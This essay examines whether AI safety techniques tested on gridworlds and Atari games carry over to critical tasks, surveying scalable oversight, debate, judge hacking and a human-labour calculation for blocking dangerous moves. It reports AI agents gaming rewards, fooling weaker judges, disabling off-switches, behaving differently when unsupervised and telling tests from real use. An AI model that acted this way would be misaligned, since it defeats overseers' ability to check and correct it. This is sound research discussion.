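# Whether AI safety techniques tested on simple tasks hold on critical ones, and how papers should discuss scalability

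## The question and the terms it needs

An AI safety technique is a method of training, overseeing or testing an AI system to prevent harmful behaviour. Researchers usually try a new technique on a small task, such as a video game, and hope that it will later work on larger ones. A technique scales if it keeps working and remains practical to use as tasks get harder, systems get more capable and the stakes get higher.

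One very simple safety technique is to have a person watch an AI system and stop it before it does anything dangerous. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 in Atari games, where the watcher understands what is on the screen and a missed move does little harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the likely damage as some lost score or a collision with an enemy. But a system that runs a power grid may take more actions than a person can check, or take them faster than a person can judge. Amodei and colleagues raised both problems when they discussed human checks on a learning system. A grid can also fail in far more ways than a game, and a mistake may black out a region before the watcher has understood the alarm.

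AI research is a second large task where the change is already under way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In August 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. A person still oversees the system, as in the Atari game, but it is much less clear what mistakes that person would catch.

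### Tasks, training and agents

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from biased decisions to catastrophes. The term "safety technique" is equally broad and covers both hate speech filters and methods for catching sabotage.

A toy task is a small, cheap research task on which failure does no harm and success is easy to check. The gridworlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) are good examples. In each one, a program moves one cell at a time towards a goal on a board of at most ten cells by ten. A critical task is one on which failure could do large or irreversible damage to society. Running a power grid is critical, and so is much of AI research, because a flaw in training code can pass into a future model, where developers may not detect it.

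Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, some of them earn reward, and training makes those actions more likely. In a gridworld, a simple formula can set the reward, such as 50 points for reaching the goal minus one for every step. No such formula exists for a good summary of a news article, though most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the reward because no person could judge every attempt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that RLHF is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an output than to produce a good one. If so, RLHF is likely to work poorly where people cannot judge the output either.

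An agent is an AI system that takes many actions in an environment rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent might move a company's records to a new database, where a chatbot would only explain how. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interaction with the world and internal processing, even when both use the same language model. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads in a few sentences that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would receive a stream of ordinary office material, including colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, an email about a new model version and a folder of deployment instructions, and nobody would point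 out that it had a choice to make. A reassuring answer to the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about the agent, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their own evidence is preliminary and the matter is still open.

They doubt transfer, the idea that good behaviour learned or measured in one setting also appears in another. The usual threat to transfer is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it later meets. The shift can be tiny. In one gridworld from Leike and colleagues, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test then moves the bridge by one cell. After a million training steps, agents built with two leading algorithms of the time averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the altered board. Some ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode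 ended.

Those agents failed visibly. Amodei and colleagues worried more about systems that are confident when they are wrong. A speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings, for example, is often confident in its wrong transcriptions of noisy ones. Similarly, in their grid example, an agent wrongly concludes that a region is short of power, sees no danger of overload, and overloads the grid.

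### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" has two definitions. Amodei and colleagues introduced it as the problem of training a system to behave well when people have time to inspect only a few of its results carefully and must rely on cursory checks for the rest. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would be the verdict of a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has that much time for every training example. The robot must therefore learn mostly from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals can mislead, because a mess under the rug is not visible.

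*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Unlike the supervisor in the office, who lacks time, the supervisor Bowman and colleagues have in mind lacks the knowledge to tell good work from bad, and would still lack it after a week of inspection.

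Researchers can test whether a technique saves human effort by counting the hours people spend. Testing whether it helps people supervise a system that knows more than they do also requires ground truth, a trusted answer against which to check the supervisor's judgement. Bowman and colleagues get this by bringing in experts, or an existing answer key, only at the end. A method that cuts labelling hours by nine tenths may be excellent and still not help with work that the labellers cannot understand.

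Papers often conflate the two. Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for their broader goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the problem of systems whose capabilities exceed the evaluator's, but that paper's section on the subject frames the problem differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both parts, noting that supervision is hard to scale when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

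Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm overseers long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. This is plausible for software, but the two problems are related. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well. Reviewers who don't have time to read the code may also become less able to understand it after some months.

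### Which tasks are critical

"Critical" is easy to say and hard to pin down. One attempt comes from *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, an essay about how elaborate a technique must be before powerful systems reliably do what people want. It introduces "high impact tasks": powerful tasks that significantly change the strategic situation with respect to AI and reduce the overall risk. Its examples run from the nearly practical to the very remote:

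- making a computer system proof against any attacker, quickly and cheaply
- predicting the long-term consequences of political or corporate decisions, reliably and better than any human
- making transmissible vaccines to counteract bioweapons
- finding ways to enhance human intelligence drastically and quickly
- building self-sufficient, self-replicating nanotechnology safely
- managing a large part of the economy and the military through drones and factory robots

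The essay also includes tasks that automate safety research itself, such as finding new training objectives, evaluating the alignment of other systems, and probing them for hidden goals. It contrasts high-impact tasks with the older idea of a "pivotal act", a single action by a single system that resolves the risk. There may be many high-impact tasks, each of which reduces the risk a little.

The definition selects tasks by how much good success would do, while criticality depends on how much harm failure would do, so the list leaves out some critical tasks. Running a power grid, for example, is plainly critical but isn't on the list, because a well-run grid does nothing to reduce the risk from AI. The tasks that are on the list do tend to be critical. Nobody can recall a vaccine that spreads by itself, for instance. The tasks in safety research are perhaps the easiest to underrate, because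 a mistaken evaluation does no damage until developers trust the system that passed. The list is most useful for making claims specific. Someone who believes that a technique will work on critical tasks can be asked which of these they mean, since whether it works may well differ between cyber defence and nanotechnology.

The essay also reports that Stephen McAleese proposed treating task difficulty and the complexity of the feedback needed to train for the task as two separate dimensions. It uses a single scale instead, mainly because people who think the necessary tasks are very hard also tend to think that very complex feedback is necessary. But two quantities can be distinct even when people's opinions about them are correlated. McAleese's proposal seems better for judging a particular technique, though even two dimensions are probably too few.

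### Four differences

Critical tasks tend to differ from toy tasks in four ways: people find the work harder to judge, the system is more capable, the situations vary more, and even one error may be unacceptable. Toy tasks commonly lack all four of these features.

Judging an agent is easy in a gridworld, where anyone can see whether it has pushed a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Leike and colleagues left scalable oversight out of their collection because they found it harder to express as a gridworld. The omission is reasonable, but it is also a reason for caution, since the simplicity that makes a toy task convenient tends to exclude the cases in which nobody is sure of the right answer.

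More capable systems cause a different problem. Bowman and colleagues note that current systems differ in many important ways from the future systems that most concern them, so techniques for overseeing those future systems are often unnecessary and cumbersome today. A more capable system may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld that penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Their two agents could see whether one was present, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Newer models can sometimes work out that they are being tested without being shown, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

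Variety is a larger distribution shift than one cell of lava. The same report uses "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than a hundred contributors, lists benchmarks that would narrow this gap among its priorities for agents.

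In another gridworld, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, which would destroy it. Both algorithms solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than a hundred times during training. The gridworld resets after each failure, so the final result looks like a success. A power grid does not reset this way, so even the first error can matter. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* uses the phrase "first critical try" for the extreme case, in which a misaligned system could resist correction or do irreversible harm, and people get no second attempt.

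A technique can hold up under one of these differences and fail under another. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a fixed rule that overrides the flight software and gains height whenever the machine comes too close to the ground. The rule needs no human judgment, works on the first flight, and should keep working if the flight software improves, at least while the software cannot switch it off. It fails when the danger is one its designers did not foresee. By contrast, people are fairly good at recognising a danger they have never seen before, but the human watcher fails when the actions come too fast or the work is beyond their ability. Calling either technique "scalable" therefore tells a reader very little unless the paper names the difference it means.

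### Why researchers use toy tasks

Researchers still use toy tasks partly because they take little compute. Leike and colleagues could train each algorithm twenty times on every board, with different random starting points, and so separate a real pattern from a lucky run. Another laboratory can repeat the work exactly, and researchers can study misbehaviour without anyone getting hurt. A small board also leaves few other explanations for what the agent did.

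The greatest advantage of simple tasks is that the researchers know the right answer. Each gridworld has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score, the performance function, that measures what the designers wanted. In one gridworld, the path to the goal crosses a cell that switches the agent off half the time, and a button away from the path disables the switch. Pressing the button is better according to the reward but worse according to the hidden score. One of the two algorithms learned to press it, and the gap between the scores reveals the fault without any argument about what the agent should have done. Critical tasks usually lack a hidden score like this, though it would be the most valuable thing to have.

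Researchers still use toy tasks even as systems have grown. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) rebuilds several of the gridworlds as written scenarios for language-model agents. The off switch becomes a safety review that an agent can bypass when it releases code. In another scenario, an agent migrating a database can alter it step by step or replace it, and the description mentions only that replacing is faster. These scenarios look much more like real work, but they still have a known answer and no victims. They therefore narrow the difference in situations, but leave the difficulty of judging and the harm from a first error roughly unchanged.

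Leike and colleagues offered their grid environments as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave well where safety matters and testing is much harder. Success doesn't support an equally strong conclusion, since tests that find no problem don't prove that there is none. Readers of a successful result therefore have to ask whether it will carry over to a particular critical task. The researchers reporting it have to ask how much they should tell readers about where it should hold beyond the tested setting, and on what evidence.

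## List what the small test relied on

The first step in judging whether a result will carry over is to list each condition that made the technique work in the small test and ask what would happen without it. This requires no new experiment. If the technique is to have a person watch an Atari agent and stop its dangerous moves, the list might begin with a screen the person understands, a game slow enough to interrupt, and an agent that doesn't try to hide what it is doing. These conditions are easy to leave off because the game provided them without any extra work.

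The hard part is thinking of the conditions at all. Capability is a good place to start, because a small test almost always uses a system weaker than the one people are worried about.

### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a proposal for a safe AI system would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system's capabilities changed. He distinguishes robustness to scaling up, scaling down and relative scale.

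A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant tests this by imagining that the system actually maximised whatever it is optimising. The office-cleaning robot, for example, is rewarded when a room has no visible dirt. A weak robot can earn that reward only by cleaning, but a more capable one might cover its own camera. In one general case Garrabrant describes, designers expect a system to do a task in a particular way, but it becomes clever enough to find other, disastrous ways. In the other, they add restrictions so that the best way to earn the reward also has a side effect they want, but a stronger system finds a way around the restrictions.

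Robustness to scaling down means that safety doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It is safe if its predictions are perfect, but otherwise the errors may multiply as the system stacks many predicted people together, and it can end up pursuing a goal that looks random. If each of a hundred stacked predictions independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only 37% of the time. Garrabrant doesn't expect a weakened system to keep working, but he thinks designers may be able to make it fail gracefully.

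Relative scale concerns how the capabilities of a system's parts compare. Suppose one part, the suggester, proposes plans and another, the verifier, looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

Garrabrant did not insist that every proposal pass. He expected large jumps in capability to come quickly, but he thought robustness to scale was very hard to achieve, so people might have to rely on fragile systems and be careful not to push them too far. To do that, they need some idea of where the limits are, which is a good reason to write the list even for a technique that will fail some of it.

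One reader who commented on *Robustness to Scale* worried less about scaling down and relative scale, because people can often measure both. Scaling down gives little reason for concern if tests show that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. For relative capability, theory sometimes helps too. The reader's own scheme probably needed to assume only that one more training update does not make a model much better. Another reader replied that this assumption is too weak when the two sides have different jobs, since training may improve a model faster at one job than at the other. In a later reply to Garrabrant, the commenter adamShimi doubted that there is any general reason to expect parts trained in the same way to differ much in power.

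A recent experiment at Google DeepMind supports the worry that equally capable models can be unevenly matched when they have different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play both sides of a debate about maths problems. It wrote solutions as the generator and attacked them as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Both players had the same weights, so neither had a general advantage. In early runs, however, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Measurement is still the right response to the problem of relative scale, but researchers should measure how well each side does its own job rather than rely on equal general capability.

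Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) defends the idea of scaling down, though it admits that the idea at first seemed to criticize only solutions that work in the limit, which nobody had. The essay applies the idea to a common type of argument, that some technique would be enough if people did it perfectly. Its main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Developers who understood a model completely could catch every problem before it appeared, but if their understanding is only very good, the argument fails because the problem may be in the part they don't understand. In this version the technique falls short, whereas Garrabrant had a weaker AI system in mind. Conjecture's version is probably more useful for critical tasks, since people will have to rely on techniques that are good but imperfect.

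### Whether more computing power helps

A safety technique that still works on more capable AI agents will nevertheless protect people less each year if the agents keep improving with computing power (compute) and the technique doesn't. The "Sweet Lesson" is the proposal that safety techniques should also improve as developers use more compute on them. The name plays on Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that general methods able to use more compute have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human expertise.

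Several lines of research aim at this property:

- deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, and can reason for longer
- debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, and can argue for more rounds
- Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would estimate the risk that an action leads to catastrophe, with estimates that converge on the correct one as it computes for longer
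- interpretability tools that explain the most important parts of a model first and the rest as the budget grows

More compute only helps if the procedure converges to safe behavior. Theorists can therefore ask what a technique would do with unlimited resources, while experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. In RLHF, for example, the limit matters because when developers train a system for longer against a fixed reward model, the predicted reward keeps rising but the real quality of the outputs eventually falls. Using compute for a larger reward model reduces the gap between the two.

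Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge in debate with a weaker one, the model learned to fool it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for the loss. This is the kind of scaling the Sweet Lesson recommends. Longer critiques also use more compute, but they made the judging worse. A claim that a technique scales with compute is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the compute is used for.

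In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented researcher Stephen McAleer's case for this approach and said where he disagreed with it. McAleer argues that a little safety training at the end of development is not enough for agents trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Such an agent may be able to tell the safety exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. McAleer also would not rely on small, trusted models as monitors, because he expects the agents to outsmart them. He proposes training a grader against an opponent that keeps looking for ways to fool it, then using the grader throughout the agent's main training and afterwards.

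Brown agreed that a small amount of safety training at the end would be insufficient. But he thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than doing the task. He also doubts that these agents pose a fundamentally new problem, and thinks more reinforcement learning amplifies familiar ones such as reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers intended. If so, researchers who study reward hacking in weak agents are at least studying the right problem.

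Brown also pointed out that training McAleer's grader requires ground truth, because somebody has to know when the opponent has fooled it. On tasks without ground truth, developers could only hope that the grader's reliability transfers. Extra compute does not remove the need for ground truth, so that condition stays on the list.

### The paradigmatic gap

Questions about capability and compute rest on the assumption that future systems will be stronger versions of present ones. The "paradigmatic gap", a phrase from 2018, is the worry that the technology itself will change before anyone needs the technique. Such a change can make a problem disappear, or leave the problem in place and make the old solution useless. The standard illustration is transport. In the 1890s, New York had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner might have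 worked on removing it. Then cars replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but created exhaust fumes. Collisions remained a danger, but airbags and stop lights are nothing like the measures people took against runaway horses.

Krakovna and Leike (2018), in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, replied that someone in the age of horses could have invented brakes, stop lights or seat belts, all of which would have been useful in cars. Leike suggested imagining super-fast horses, which might have led people to think of highways without pedestrians. Some worries would have been unfounded, such as the fear that high speed harms the body, but Krakovna and Leike thought this was an acceptable downside of preparing early.

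They also rated the assumptions behind the machine learning of the time by how much safety work relied on each one and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They relied strongly on reinforcement learning and said that they would be very surprised if general AI did without it. So far this looks right, since the agents that worry McAleer are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The only assumption they relied on strongly but didn't strongly expect to last was that an agent picks from a set of separate actions. Language models do pick from a fixed set of word fragments, but an agent that can write and run code has no fixed list of things it can do.

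Krakovna and Leike disagreed about the most revealing item, the assumption that systems optimise separate "tasks" or "objectives". Krakovna took this to mean that developers train an agent from scratch for each task. Leike took it to mean only that the agent has some objective, perhaps one as broad as maximising human approval. Language models overturned the assumption of training from scratch, because they learn from an enormous amount of text before they are used for any particular task. Human approval, meanwhile, became a standard training signal. The right assumption was on the list, but its wording was too vague to show what was at risk.

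In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) separate the kind of system, such as an agent or a system that holds conversations, from the method used to build it, such as reinforcement learning or neural networks. A safety problem may belong to either one or to a combination. For example, a classifier is much harder to interpret when it is built from a neural network than from a simple decision tree. They ask researchers to state in each paper which kind of system and which method they assume.

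### What survived the move to language models

Enough time has passed to check whether the worry was justified. The 2017 gridworlds are a good test because researchers have now repeated them with language models.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four large models the boards as text, without explaining the goal. On one board, Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a small track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini learned to step on and off a single arrow, and its hidden score was 12.7, against a maximum of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the reward, and the same trick appeared at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the visible reward settled at about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero. Before training, the smaller models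 had done badly on both measures, without this gap.

The old problem therefore remained, but its cause changed. A 2017 agent began by moving around the board at random, whereas a language model is capable enough to go straight to the nearest reward, so it never tries the safer route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this outcome. A bonus for varied behaviour, a standard fix in reinforcement learning, left the exploit in place at a lower setting and made training collapse at a higher one.

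Some of the failure also came from not telling the models the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without being told. Nobody could have given a 2017 agent that instruction in words. The large models also had almost no trouble with the island surrounded by water. But a good score can mislead. On the board with an off switch, one model scored extremely well because it mistook the switch for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

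*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* supports the same conclusion. Its agents write rules for themselves after each round of attempts. In Boat Race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started out going the right way around, with a hidden score of 20. After it reflected on the reward alone, its median score was −10, but when a one-bit warning marked each dangerous step, it stayed at 20. Agents with these warnings also learned to avoid the hazards in the written office scenarios. They needed only 5 to 15 attempts. However, the warnings came from the hidden score, which a real workplace doesn't have.

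The techniques of the period have held up less well than the problems. Impact measures, for example, penalise an agent for changing its surroundings too much. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observing the state of the world. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly checked for risky actions during evaluation, whereas reinforcement learning researchers used penalties in training.

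Attainable utility preservation, a measure of an agent's impact, relied on a small, fully known world. It compares an action *a* with a cautious default *a₀*, such as doing nothing. For each of several side goals, it takes *Q(a)*, the best result the agent could still achieve after the action, and adds up the differences |*Q(a)* − *Q(a₀)*| to get a penalty. A program can calculate *Q* on a small grid but not in an office. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* removes this limitation by replacing *Q* with scores from any set of overseers. Its method chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty. The weight λ rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. However, the method requires somebody to notice each harm, and controlling the long-run average doesn't protect against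 a first error that nobody can undo.

Work on image classifiers carried over to language models even less well. The best defences for classifiers came with a proof that small enough changes to an image could not alter its classification. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that attacks on language models have no comparable limit, since an attacker can type anything. Even the original problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

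Debate was proposed in 2018 and is now used to train language models, as is learning from human preferences. It is still unclear whether debate works with weak judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

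These cases are a small sample, and researchers probably revisit the problems they expect to find again. Still, the problems seem to have lasted longer than most of the solutions. The techniques that lasted needed little more than a system that produces outputs and someone to compare them, while the others depended on a fully known world or a strict limit on inputs.

### An invented technique: a model that checks plans

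Suppose that an agent must write a plan before it acts, and a second model approves or rejects the plan. In a small test, researchers hide a dangerous step in 100 plans for office tasks, and the checker catches 95 of them. A list for this result might look like this:

| Condition in the small test | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The checker understands every step | It approves plans that it cannot follow, or rejects anything unfamiliar |
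| Nobody trains or selects plans to pass the check | Plans get better at passing, whether or not they are safe |
| The checker and the agent make different mistakes | The checker misses the errors that the agent is most likely to make |
| The agent does what the plan says, and nothing else | The check covers a document but not the agent's behaviour |
| The researchers know which plans are dangerous | Nobody can calculate how many dangerous plans get through |
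| A missed plan does no harm | Missing five in a hundred may be far too many |

The design is nearly the same as Garrabrant's suggester and verifier, which suggests it may fail when the agent outgrows the checker. The condition about training and selection is likely to break sooner, because it can break without any change in capability. Developers may let the agent revise a rejected plan and submit it again. If the checker misses 5% of dangerous plans and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty dangerous versions gets through. Developers may also use the checker's approval as a reward, because this reduces rejections.

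In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Wang trained small language models on school maths problems and rewarded answers that a separate, frozen model judged correct. One judge, six times the size of the model in training, accepted 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% later in training. A stronger judge, almost five times the size of its model, went from 22% to 54%. That model's accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve, though it rose by about five percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The stronger judge accepted one answer that was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A plan with a single bad step could look just as convincing to a judge.

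Relative capability still matters. Within a family of models, Wang found that larger judges were fooled less deeply, and Kenton and colleagues saw faster failure with a weaker judge. But Wang's judges were mostly larger than the models they judged, and training still weakened them. This suggests that the disagreement between Brown and McAleer about small monitors depends partly on how developers use the monitor. A weaker model may monitor an agent well if the agent has never trained against it, but badly once the monitor's approval becomes the reward. Maths answers differ from plans, so a checker of plans might do better or worse.

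Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

### Doubts without rates

A list can include only the conditions its writer thinks of, and it doesn't estimate how often a technique will fail. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes judges that mark an answer correct when it is only an opening brace or a claim to be correct. A careful list would include both flaws. But training reinforces a trick only if the model tries it and the judge rewards it, so knowing a judge's flaws is not enough to predict which ones a model will exploit.

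Outcomes can vary widely even when the listed conditions are the same. Wang scored how much more readily each judge accepted wrong answers after training, from 0 (no more than at the start) to 1 (all of them). With the same small model in training, three judges of seven to eight billion parameters scored between 0.37 and 0.85, though the list of conditions would have been identical for all three. Wang also tried to predict these scores from measurements made before training, but a blind test on three new judges was inconclusive.

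For most of the conditions in the table, researchers can quantify a doubt only by running an experiment. Human attention is an exception, because a researcher who knows how many decisions a person must check, and how long each one takes, can calculate the total time needed in advance.

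## Calculate the human labour: blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) show how to do this calculation. They tested whether an agent watched by a human could learn an Atari game without making a single unacceptable mistake. Their technique succeeded in two games and partly succeeded in a third. They then estimated how many hours of watching a harder game would take, and concluded that the technique as built would not scale.

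### Why trial and error needs errors

The agents used model-free reinforcement learning, so they had no internal model for predicting what an action would do and learned only from rewards they had received. Such an agent can't learn that an action is terrible until it has tried that action or a similar one. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders gives the example of a self-driving car that gets a penalty for running people over. The car would have to hit people many times before it learned to avoid them.

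Saunders and colleagues had a person block the agent's dangerous actions before they reached the game, because the alternatives have drawbacks. Developers could let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. They could also train the agent to copy a careful human, but it would copy imperfectly, and further trial and error could bring dangerous actions back. Feedback on recorded clips, as in learning from human preferences, comes after the damage is done.

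At each step, the person sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and gives the agent a penalty instead of its reward. Saunders and colleagues don't formally define "catastrophic", but they use it for anything the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

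The software records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold, which the researchers set low because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed catastrophe. Once the Blocker does well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

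The scheme only works if a person has time to step in, so the researchers slowed the games down. They also chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent by changing the agent's action at the last moment. The overseer therefore had to recognise danger but didn't need to play well. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

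### Three games and a comparison agent

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, they chose the agent's paddle going close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, they chose the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, watching every frame. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent that had a human overseer at first but afterwards was only penalized for catastrophes, not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score an agent could achieve, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The Space Invaders software capped every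 reward and penalty at 1, which made such a large penalty impossible.

Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, which is still about a hundred deaths in every million frames. The comparison agent did much better than the agents without oversight, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

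The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence of transfer between agents, but the catastrophe was about as simple as possible, since the Blocker only had to detect that the paddle was low and moving lower.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The comparison agent kept returning to actions that had brought it large penalties. This happened because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. (The term is unrelated to the catastrophes in the games.) The agent first causes some catastrophes, is penalised and learns to avoid them. Its new experience then contains no catastrophes, so nothing in its training reinforces the lesson that they are bad. Eventually it tries one again, and the cycle repeats.

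Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in Pong by counting how often an agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was active. The agent normally chose its actions partly at random, which might have caused some of the attempts. But when the researchers made it always choose the action it rated highest, attempts rose from 0.012 to 0.079 per episode. When they kept the randomness and switched off learning, attempts fell to 0.003. With both learning and randomness off, there were none. In an agent that had already mastered Pong and was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

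A large penalty is therefore not enough to keep such an agent safe while it learns, so the Blocker has to stay in place until learning ends. The result is more encouraging for an agent that developers stop training before release, at least if it faces the same situations afterwards.

### The Blocker that failed late

An early Blocker in Road Runner worked well for most of the run, but after 16 million frames, deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a new version of a known trick, which is to die at the right moment so that the game repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

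The Blocker was trained on about 20,000 frames collected early in training, when the agent wasn't yet doing this. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the Blocker failed because the position was unfamiliar. However, they then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the existing labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The failure may therefore have come from wrong labels as well as from situations missing from the training data. In either case, a test that ended at 15 million frames would have missed it.

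The agent learned to defeat the Blocker without intending to. It found the trick by trying actions at random, and training then reinforced the trick, as it did the wrong answers in Wang's experiments.

### The cost formula

To estimate the human time, start with the total number of observations a person must label. If each takes *t* seconds on average, the cost is

*C* = *t* × (number of observations).

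Most observations are safe, but the Blocker also needs to see some number *N* of catastrophes in order to recognise them. Let *ρ* be the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophe. The total number of observations is then *ρ* × *N*, so

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the training data contained 120 catastrophes. The human labour was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. This matches the time the overseers spent because all three numbers come from the same session, so the result is a prediction only when one of the numbers changes.

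Saunders and colleagues then changed *ρ* to the value for a more careful agent. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and *ρ* had risen to around 100,000. If they had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one already trained on a similar game, teaching the classifier that the paddle shouldn't go too low would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds of labelling. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

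Labelling takes longer with a safer agent because the person spends nearly all of the time watching safe behaviour. Each catastrophe in the training data took about two minutes of watching with the new agent, and would have taken 22 hours with the careful one. The careful agent needs a Blocker less, but one attempted catastrophe in 100,000 observations is still too many if a single catastrophe would be unacceptable, and the agent may be less careful in a new setting.

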